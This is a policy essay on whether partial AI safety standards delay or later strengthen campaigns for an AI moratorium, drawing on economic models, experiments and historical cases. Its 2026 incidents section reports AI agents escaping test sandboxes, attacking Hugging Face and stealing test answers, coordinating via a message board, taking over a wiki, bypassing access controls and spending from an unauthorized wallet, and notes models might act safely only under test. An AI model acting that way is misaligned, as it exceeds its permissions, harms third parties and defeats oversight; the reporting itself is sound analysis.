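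Both accident figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often an AI accident leads to a stricter rule. But the attack on Hugging Face was this kind of event. It caused no known injuries, and a better containment standard might have prevented both the attack and California's suit over it.

### A model of preemption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, turned the idea of preemption into an economic theory. Consumers who want a pollution law have to spend time and money organizing and lobbying for it. Firms can deter them by voluntarily cutting pollution just enough that the remaining benefit of a law wouldn't justify the effort.

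A simplified version needs four quantities. M is the harm that a law would prevent, V is the harm that the firms already prevent voluntarily, K is the cost of a campaign and p is the chance that it succeeds. If the firms keep up their voluntary effort either way, a campaign is worth starting only when

p × (M − V) > K

The firms act first. The smallest effort that stops the campaign is

V = M − K/p

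Suppose a law would prevent $60 million of harm, and a campaign for it costs $15 million and has a 50% chance of success. If firms do nothing, the campaign has an expected benefit of $30 million, twice its cost, so people start it. If the firms voluntarily prevent $30 million of harm, the law would prevent only another $30 million. The campaign's expected benefit then falls to $15 million, which only equals its cost.

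Acting first must also be worthwhile for the firms. Suppose preventing all $60 million of harm would cost them $60 million, but preventing the first half would cost only $15 million. A campaign would have a 50% chance of forcing them to pay the full $60 million, so its expected cost to them is $30 million. Acting first therefore saves them $15 million on average.

The public also does better, getting $30 million for certain from the voluntary effort instead of an expected $15 million from a campaign ($30 million in benefits minus $15 million in costs). In this version of the model, preemption always leaves the public at least as well off as a campaign against firms that do nothing, and the advantage is (1 − p) × V. The benefit comes entirely from the threat of a campaign, because the firms would have no reason to do anything if nobody could organize.

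Maxwell and colleagues found evidence that such a threat can change firms' behavior. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and firms reduced their releases of toxic chemicals where membership grew. A growing AI protest movement might similarly lead companies to write better frameworks even if it never wins a moratorium.

The public can still lose if the example changes. Most obviously, the firms may promise to prevent $30 million of harm but prevent only $10 million. Campaigners who believe the promise won't fight, so the public gets less than the $15 million it could have expected if they had fought. This risk is serious in AI because outsiders can check little of what developers do.

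Firms can also wait for the campaigners to disperse and then cut back on safety measures, as SB 53 would let a developer do. If restarting the campaign costs $24 million instead of $15 million, the firms need to prevent only $12 million of harm to keep it from restarting, which is again less than the public would have expected from the original campaign.

Campaigners may represent only a small part of the people at risk. Suppose the total benefit to everyone affected is ten times what the campaigners count, so that the law would prevent $600 million of harm and the voluntary effort prevents $300 million. A $15 million campaign would then have an expected benefit of $150 million on top of the voluntary effort, but the campaigners don't run it because they consider only their own share. Frontier AI probably resembles this case more than local pollution does, because many of the people at risk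 live in other countries or are too young to vote.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how firms, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delaying a rule on river pollution by a few years adds a few more years of damage, but during a similar delay in regulating frontier AI, companies might build models much more dangerous than today's.

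A weak safety standard can stop a campaign for a moratorium only if the campaign was barely worth running. A moratorium would prevent more harm than a standard, but a campaign for one is usually less likely to succeed. Suppose a moratorium would prevent 90 units of harm, and campaigning for it takes effort equivalent to 8 units and has a 10% chance of success. The expected benefit is 9 units, so the campaign is barely worthwhile. A standard that prevents 20 of those units lowers the expected benefit to 7, so the campaign stops. If the chance of success were 50%, the expected benefit would still be 35 units with the standard in place, and the campaign would continue.

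This result should reassure people who support both standards and a moratorium. If the standard in the same example prevented only 2 units of harm, the campaign would still be worth 8.8 and would continue. A nearly useless standard hardly changes the calculation for anyone who knows how little it does. So it can do much political damage only if people overrate it or want an excuse to avoid something burdensome.

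### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested preemption directly in experiments with voters, environmental activists reached through the Audubon conservation society, and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programs, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The activists' and officials' response is the most worrying, because they know more than most voters and do most of the work of getting a law passed.

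The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This creates a trade-off for AI, because a standard that more companies join is better at preventing harm but also makes a law less likely. For now, holdouts such as DeepSeek and Mistral probably limit the effect, because nobody can truthfully tell a legislator that the whole industry has the problem under control.

Preemption may also delay regulation only briefly. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra used the e-cigarette maker JUUL as one of his examples. JUUL announced in late 2018 that it would stop selling most of its flavors in shops, but the US government restricted flavored cartridges in early 2020.

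Other behavioral scientists tested whether a small government policy could weaken support for a large one. The large policy was a $40-per-ton carbon tax, and the small one was a "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In the first experiment, participants imagined being policymakers. Half could choose only whether to adopt the tax, while the other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

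The team ran six experiments. In some, they changed the order of the questions instead of the options offered, so that people decided on the nudge either before or after the tax. They also repeated the test with pensions, where the large policy was higher Social Security contributions and the small one was automatic enrollment in a savings plan.

| Comparison | Participants | Support for the large policy, alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
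|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax, costs stressed again | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with an unrelated pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order changed | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Social Security, order changed | 401 | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
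| Social Security, public policy graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% |

The drops of 8 or 9 points in the second and third rows and the drop in the last row could be chance, but the pattern across all the experiments is hard to dismiss. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first made little difference to support for the nudge. The effect also appeared among public policy graduates, despite their training and even though more than half of them had held a job that influenced policy.

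Participants mostly rated the nudge as much less painful than the tax and, wrongly, as at least as effective. The researchers concluded that a cheap policy gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying for it. Their last experiment supports this explanation. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. But it was 72% when the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and 73% when they instead pointed out that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge stayed at about 80% throughout.

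So an honest description of the small policy removed the problem without visibly reducing support for that policy. A defender of SB 53 could do the same by saying how much danger the law leaves, as the Carnegie Endowment report does when it calls the law a first step. The experiments can't show that the effect of one such sentence would last through months of advertising and lobbying, because participants answered minutes after reading a description and their decision was hypothetical.

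Two other studies found partly the opposite. When companies announced changes to their own practices, support for a law requiring the same changes could rise, depending on people's politics. Some people may take the announcement as a sign that there is a real problem to regulate. A voluntary standard can therefore help a campaign to make that standard compulsory, though a moratorium would require much more than companies have already agreed to do.

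### What researchers have tested with AI

As of early December 2026, no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether AI self-regulation changes support for an AI law or a pause, though a few studies come close.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to see positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. Reassurance can evidently change opinions on AI, but these messages praised AI rather than describing a safety rule.

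*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) tested how safeguards affect opposition to an AI project, though these safeguards protected the AI itself. People imagined working for a technology company whose largest model had developed subjective experiences. With no further information, 34% of the public opposed the project. Opposition was 60% among people told that the company had no safeguards against the model's suffering, and 30% among those told that it had some. With about 250 people in each group, the 26-point rise is very unlikely to be chance, but the 4-point drop could easily be. People may assume that safeguards exist unless told otherwise. If they also assume this about ordinary AI safety, announcing a new standard would reassure few people, because most would already think one existed.

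The public also seems suspicious of rules that companies propose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 43% said such proposals mainly benefit the companies and 9% said they mainly protect the public. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of AI policies whose features varied at random. People generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies. Consistent with this, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government more tended to show more support for both mild and strong AI rules, though this correlation doesn't establish that trust caused the support.

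These results suggest that a weak law is more likely than a company's promise to reduce public pressure, because many voters discount the promise but see a law as the public governance they asked for. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by telling one group nothing, telling a second that California has an AI safety law, telling a third about the law, its gaps and its maximum fine, and then asking everyone about a moratorium. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points.

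### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world. Researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising amounts of strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. Activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of women demonstrated against testing in cities across the United States.

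The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already tried a moratorium on nuclear testing, which began in late 1958 without a signed agreement. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the two countries carried out about 175 tests, more than in any other year.

Negotiators then tried to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. In August 1963 the negotiators settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. To win over his military chiefs, President Kennedy promised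 them a vigorous program of underground testing. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Testing moved underground and continued for three decades. The three original parties carried out about 575 tests before signing the treaty and about 1,200 afterward. Their average rose from about 32 a year to about 42, though the earlier figure includes the 1940s, when there were few tests, and the moratorium. The treaty hardly slowed the development of new warheads, which many of the protesters had wanted to stop.

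The protest movement shrank. SANE turned much of its attention to Vietnam, and Americans did not protest against nuclear weapons in such numbers again until the early 1980s. The historian Paul Boyer cited polls in which the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1964. Governments didn't finish a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

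All of this is consistent with preemption. Fallout had given ordinary parents a reason to care about weapons policy, and the treaty removed the fallout but left the weapons. But other events could have calmed people too. The Cuban missile crisis had ended peacefully in October 1962, and Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline. The Vietnam War would probably have drawn activists away even without the treaty. No one can say how much of the decline the treaty caused.

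There were still good reasons to sign the treaty. Harm from fallout adds up, so each test that moved underground spared people some radiation. The average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had fallen by more than 90% by 2000, even though France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

A full ban was also not on offer. The negotiators had disagreed about inspections for years, and Kennedy had to make promises even to get the partial treaty past his own military. If the protesters had persuaded him to refuse it, the most likely result would have been more atmospheric testing, an angrier public and a slightly better chance of a full ban. The protesters could reasonably have asked for something in between, such as a yearly limit on underground tests or a fixed date for resuming negotiations. In the treaty's preamble, the parties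 promised to seek an end to all tests but set no deadline.

### Recombinant DNA

In recombinant DNA research, the moratorium came first, and a partial standard ended it. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried about creating a bacterium that could spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. No law required this, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

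In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger, and to keep deferring the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required one of four levels of laboratory containment and, for some work, weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

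The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, and the main penalty for breaking them was losing that funding. Genentech, which started that same year to make drugs by gene splicing, did not have to follow them. Some critics therefore wanted a law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, then let them go ahead under local rules after a panel of residents studied the issue. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate all such research, public or private.

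None of the bills passed. Scientists who had supported the moratorium now lobbied against legislation, and they could point to the existing guidelines. This is what we would expect if preemption works by drawing moderates out of the coalition and giving officials a rule they prefer to keep. In 1977 it came out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had breached the guidelines by using a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH certified it as safe. The Senate held a hearing but still passed no law.

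Congress also had a better reason to lose interest, because by 1977 most experts thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared. Researchers had fed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to human volunteers and found that it usually died out in the gut within days. Kennedy cited the new evidence when he withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. Since the guidelines and the evidence both weakened the case for legislation, nobody can tell how the bills would have done without the guidelines.

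The NIH's 1976 rule on gene-splicing experiments, which left out private companies, looks wise in hindsight. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the experiments it governed, and from the early 1980s diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria. The NIH loosened its precautions several times as it learned more, and Congress would probably have been slower to amend a statute. But the outcome was good in large part because the danger was small. If the early fears had been right, leaving out private companies could have allowed a disaster, and the people who chose the rule did not know at the time whether those fears were right.

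The organizers at Asilomar had also set aside the question of biological weapons. At about that time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret program that used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Neither the NIH guidelines nor any of the bills in Congress could have applied to it.

Researchers have a harder time finding out whether the danger is real with frontier AI than with gene splicing. Biologists could settle much of the argument by measuring how long a weakened bacterium survived. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a future model would escape human control, partly because such a model might behave safely only while being tested. Adopting a partial standard instead of a moratorium is much riskier when nobody can run that kind of test soon afterward.

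## How failing standards can strengthen demands for a moratorium

A weak standard can reduce support for a moratorium at first and increase it later, if the standard fails and people notice. Whaling countries relied on catch limits for more than thirty years before voting for a moratorium, and the failure of those limits was one of the best arguments for it. Someone who wants frontier AI development to stop might support a weak law because they expect it to fail. This is a gamble, because the failure has to be visible and come before the harm that a moratorium would have prevented.

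### How a failure helps a campaign

A written rule makes an accusation against a company easier to prove. Without one, critics have to show that the company did something dangerous, and the company can bring in experts who disagree. Once the company has published a limit, critics only have to compare the limit with what the company did. For example, critics didn't need to take a position on AI risk to see that xAI had released a model that lied more often than the company's own limit allowed. xAI could still reply that the limit didn't cover coding models, and a rule helps critics less the more room it leaves for such replies.

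Reporting duties can give a campaign evidence that it couldn't get otherwise. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait leave people exposed. They see California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it makes companies disclose some of what they know. But SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so a campaign can't use them.

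A government that wants to halt the largest training runs must also know who is running them and be able to check that they have stopped. Safety standards can help with both. New York's RAISE Act will give the state a list of large developers and their owners. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, on matters such as how they secure their models and use outside evaluators, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). If the answers fall short, the office can evaluate a model itself. Inspectors who can do that could probably also check whether a company was obeying a halt. Officials get much less practice at such checks under a law that relies on companies' own reports.

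A failed standard can also take away the main argument against a moratorium, which is that milder rules would be enough. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 70% chance that standards can control frontier AI. If they can, the legislator expects a 20% chance of a serious incident in any year, and if they can't, an 80% chance. After a year with an incident, the legislator's confidence in standards should fall to

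0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

After a year without a failure, the legislator's confidence that standards can work should rise to 90%. Trying out a standard therefore helps the moratorium campaign only if the trial goes badly. A campaigner who is sure that standards can't work should expect the trial to lower the legislator's confidence to about 48% on average. The legislator, who is less sure of this, should expect no change on average.

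Poor compliance makes an incident weaker evidence against a standard. If companies often ignore the standard, an incident is fairly likely even if the standard would have worked. If that chance is 60% instead of 20%, an incident lowers the legislator's confidence only to 64%, because the legislator can reasonably conclude that the state should enforce the rule before giving up on it. Campaigners who hope to learn from a standard's failure therefore have a reason to want companies to follow it.

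A small increase in the chance of winning a moratorium can be enough to revive a campaign for one. In the earlier example of preemption, the campaign had a 10% chance of success, and a partial standard made it no longer worth running. If the standard's failure raised that chance to 12%, the campaign would be worth running again, even if the standard still prevented as much harm as before.

### Commercial whaling

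In December 1946 the main whaling countries signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC) and gave it the power to limit catches. Its limit for the Antarctic, where most of the hunting took place, was at first 16,000 "blue whale units" a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. Fleets could fill the limit with any mixture of species, so they could rely on the more common fin whales and still kill every blue whale they found. Any member could also object to a decision within 90 days and then legally ignore it.

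The limit was much too high. In the 1962–63 season it was still 15,000 units, and the fleets found only about three-quarters of that many, so it didn't reduce the catch. The commission then cut the limit repeatedly, to 2,300 units by 1971–72, but whalers had already killed most of the blue whales and humpbacks before the cuts began.

Compliance was also poor. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) estimates that Soviet fleets ignored quotas and prohibitions and illegally killed about 180,000 whales over three decades, about a third of their total catch. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but the true number was nearly 18 times as high, according to *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets but mostly helped them meet production targets. The Soviet government also stalled a system of international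 observers for years, according to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* (1999). The IWC began placing observers on whaling fleets in 1972, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. Soviet and Japanese whalers then monitored each other, and some illegal hunting continued.

In June 1972 a United Nations environment conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The United States proposed one to the IWC a few weeks later and lost by six votes to four. In 1973 the IWC voted eight to five in favor, short of the three-quarters majority that the whaling convention requires. Many of the commission's scientists opposed a blanket ban because some whale populations were still healthy.

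Australia proposed a compromise in 1974, and the commission adopted it instead of the moratorium. The New Management Procedure gave each whale population its own catch limit, based on the maximum sustainable yield, which is the largest number of whales that hunters can take every year without shrinking the population. Scientists assumed that a population produces this yield at about 60% of its original size. At that size, fleets could take 90% of the yield. The limit fell by a tenth of that amount for each 1% the population was below that size, so hunting had to stop at 10% below.

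For example, suppose a population was originally 100,000 and yields 2,400 whales a year when it is at 60,000.

| Estimated population | Catch limit |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2,160 |
| 57,000 | 1,080 |
| 54,000 or fewer | 0 |

The procedure was far stricter than the old limits because it imposed an automatic moratorium for any population in serious trouble. It soon protected most fin whales, and the IWC's total catch limits fell by roughly two-thirds between 1973 and 1982.

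But the procedure needed numbers that nobody had, partly because whales are hard to count in the open ocean. If the example population was actually 51,000 and scientists estimated 60,000, fleets could legally take 2,160 whales a year from a population they should have left alone. Scientists also worked from past catch records, and the Soviet records were false. By the early 1980s, they often couldn't agree on how large a population was or how much hunting it could stand.

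In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990.

The catch limits probably delayed this vote. In 1973 the moratorium fell only two votes short, and the 1974 compromise gave hesitant members something else to vote for. Whalers killed roughly 200,000 whales during the ten years in which the Stockholm conference had wanted them to stop hunting. An earlier moratorium wouldn't have saved all of those whales, because Japan and the Soviet Union took most of the catch and could have objected and kept hunting, as they did in 1973 when the IWC limited the minke whale catch.

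The limits also helped to bring the moratorium about. Supporters of the 1974 procedure had offered science as the alternative to a ban, but in 1982 the scientists couldn't supply the numbers, and uncertainty became an argument for the blanket ban it had been used to oppose in 1972. The existing rules made a ban easy to adopt, because the moratorium was legally a catch limit set at zero and members didn't need a new treaty. A limit of zero is also easier to check than a quota, because a single freshly killed whale on a factory ship proves a violation.

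American law added some force to the IWC's limits by allowing the government to restrict imports from countries that undermined them. In 1974 officials formally cited Japan and the Soviet Union for exceeding the minke limit, but President Ford decided against sanctions. In the 1980s, however, Japan agreed to drop its objection to the moratorium after the United States threatened Japanese fishing rights in American waters. Norway, Iceland and Japan have all hunted commercially since, but the world's catch fell from more than 10,000 whales a year to a couple of thousand at most.

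Other causes may have mattered more than the failure of the limits. Fourteen countries voted or abstained on the moratorium in 1972, compared with 37 in 1982. Most of the newcomers had no whaling industry, and environmental groups had encouraged some of them to join the IWC. Newcomers cast at least 15 of the 25 votes in favor in 1982, since four of the original fourteen (Iceland, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union) voted no. With only its 1972 members, the IWC might well have replaced the failed procedure with another. The public had also grown fond of whales, and cheaper oils had taken over most of whale oil's market.

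The Soviet cheating, which included the worst violations, can't have added to the pressure for a moratorium, because hardly anyone knew about it. Some IWC scientists had suspicions, but Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, didn't publish an account of it until 1994. The moratorium came after a visible failure of the legal limits themselves. If independent observers had counted humpbacks on Soviet ships in 1960, the campaign for a moratorium might have started a decade earlier.

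### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new or greater abilities, such as spreading more easily among mammals. This research can help scientists recognize dangerous strains, but an escaped virus could start a pandemic. American policy on it has moved from a halt to a partial standard and back to a halt.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let about half of them resume. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a rule that a health department panel would review a proposal before it could be funded if the work could reasonably be expected to make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

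The system applied only to research that the health department funded, and the agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to the panel. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. NIH staff had also decided that a grant supporting coronavirus experiments in Wuhan didn't need such a review. Nobody has shown that those experiments caused the Covid-19 pandemic, but after 2020 critics had a specific decision to attack. In 2023 Congress's auditors and a federal advisory board recommended clearer or wider rules. The Biden administration then wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

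On May 5, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials replaced the policy governing it. The order blamed the Biden administration for insufficient oversight. The NIH then flagged about 40 projects for possible suspension, many of them on tuberculosis, and scientists complained that they couldn't tell what counted as dangerous. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy, and the deadline passed in September without one.

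The weak review system gave supporters of a halt a good argument, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the halt. Few voters would have heard of the panel without the pandemic and the suspicion that it began in a laboratory. The new halt stopped federal money but left privately funded work alone. It also came a day before the broader policy, replacing a stricter standard with months of uncertainty. Campaigners for an AI moratorium could face the same problem if a government announced a halt before working out what it covered.

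### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had been breaking into other organizations' computers during tests. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The company had turned off some safeguards to test the models' hacking ability. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and stole the answers to the test. Around 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face told it (Martin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*).

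Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into real organizations during security tests. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

In September four outside researchers showed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had taken over a German wiki for software developers between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, which stored results on the wiki and left hints for later agents. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity had been more widespread than people had believed.

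OpenAI then adopted a policy of publishing such incidents whether or not they harmed anyone, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 cases. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. The four newest cases all happened in June, but OpenAI discovered three of them in August or September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

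American safety laws required few of these disclosures, if any. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a reportable incident under which the Hugging Face attack, without physical injury or enormous damage, could qualify only through the clause on models that deceive their developers. They think the clause's requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet. They also point out that the clause requires a report only if the model was deceptive, but officials may need a report to find that out.

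The EU's AI Act required the attack on Hugging Face to be reported, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, although it may not require this for future incidents. European officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the July incidents before telling the public (TVN24, *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*). OpenAI also filed a report on the German wiki. But it filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article noted that the act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it.

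| Incident | Who first made it public | Reportable in California? | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | No, according to the state | Reportable, according to Herbosch |
| Break-ins by Claude models, July | Anthropic | No, according to Mission Local | Anthropic told officials first |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Outside researchers | No, according to Mission Local | OpenAI filed a report |

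The European rules may have helped officials, but the public learned of these events from a victim, a company and outside researchers. Hugging Face would almost certainly have announced the attack even if no AI safety law had existed. So little of the public pressure that followed came from mandatory reporting.

OpenAI's voluntary policy produced far more public evidence than SB 53 did. But Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than companies that don't. A developer that watched OpenAI publish 19 cases and then attract subpoenas might look less hard for its own cases. A disclosure duty that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of not volunteering information. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project made a similar case for expanding the law, telling Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

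### What changed after the incidents

Politicians reacted quickly. President Trump told reporters that "we're looking at controls", and Senator Mark Warner said the Anthropic incident was a reason to require testing of advanced models, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In September, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois safety laws wanted companies to negotiate externally verified limits on the pace of development, though not as a substitute for government action. About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceX's AI division and Microsoft backed it, but Trump resisted these calls.

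Much of the response was a demand for better standards. OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training. Scott Wiener, who wrote that law, called for slower development at frontier companies but not for a full halt. The whaling commission similarly tightened its rules before it voted for the moratorium. It abolished the blue whale unit in 1972, adopted the New Management Procedure in 1974 and banned most factory-ship hunting in 1979. Each failure discredited only the rule that had failed, and supporters of whaling could always propose a new one.

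The FRONTIER Act shows how such a rule could come close to imposing a halt. Its original text would require developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. But they had released an earlier draft in the spring or early summer, so the attack is more likely to explain why the bill was received warmly than why it was written.

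Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. They announced it about six weeks after OpenAI's admission. Casar had already called the situation "an emergency" in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incidents probably helped prompt the bill, which neither chamber had passed by early December.

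It is harder to tell whether voters changed their minds, because the June and September polls asked questions too different to compare. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, before the public knew of the attacks, 63% preferred a temporary ban to no regulation, so support for stopping in some circumstances was clearly high before July. In the September poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68% supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, including 63% of Republicans.

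An autumn poll for the Associated Press found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted it to stop completely. Those respondents could consistently support a pause with an end date and reject a permanent ban. A pollster could measure how much the incidents had changed their views by repeating the June questions word for word.

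The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer and subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and for some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Written standards could matter in this inquiry because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. A company that advertised a safeguard and didn't use it would be in more trouble than one that had promised nothing.

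On November 12 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Their complaint cites the recent break-ins and executives' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* describes it as an unfair competition claim based on danger to public health and interference with property such as computers. The claim therefore doesn't depend on a broken safety standard. But the nonprofits also cite the failure of self-regulation, a milder remedy, objecting that no other industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

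The break-ins probably strengthened this suit more than the standards did, because they let the plaintiffs cite victims instead of forecasts. A company could respond that it had followed SB 53, which would be a legal version of preemption, but that defense would be weak in California because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

Several other causes added to the pressure for a moratorium. Many Americans worry about losing their jobs to AI, and others object to new data centers. Researchers resigned from AI companies and issued public warnings, and candidates were campaigning for the November midterms. States that sued OpenAI over harm to users also sought limits on developing new models. Florida sued in June, before the attacks became public, over harm to children and help that ChatGPT had allegedly given to school shooters. In September it asked the judge to bar the company from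 developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October over users whom ChatGPT had allegedly coached to harm themselves or others. They want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

By August 18, OpenAI had temporarily paused part of its frontier research and slowed some training while it checked its safeguards, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). After Florida's September filing, a spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards in place. No regulator had ordered this, and OpenAI could decide when the safeguards were good enough.

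## The dispute over company policies that promise a conditional pause

OpenAI chose for itself when to pause and when to resume. A company that makes a conditional pause commitment tries to settle both questions in advance by promising to stop training or releasing models if a specified danger appears before specified safeguards are ready. Since 2023, people who fear frontier AI have argued about whether such promises bring a moratorium closer or help companies avoid one. Both sides made predictions, most of which can now be checked.

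### How the promise works and where it can fail

A company that makes a conditional pause commitment takes four steps:

1. It names a capability threshold, such as giving real help to an amateur who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models to see whether any of them has reached the threshold.
3. It names the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs.
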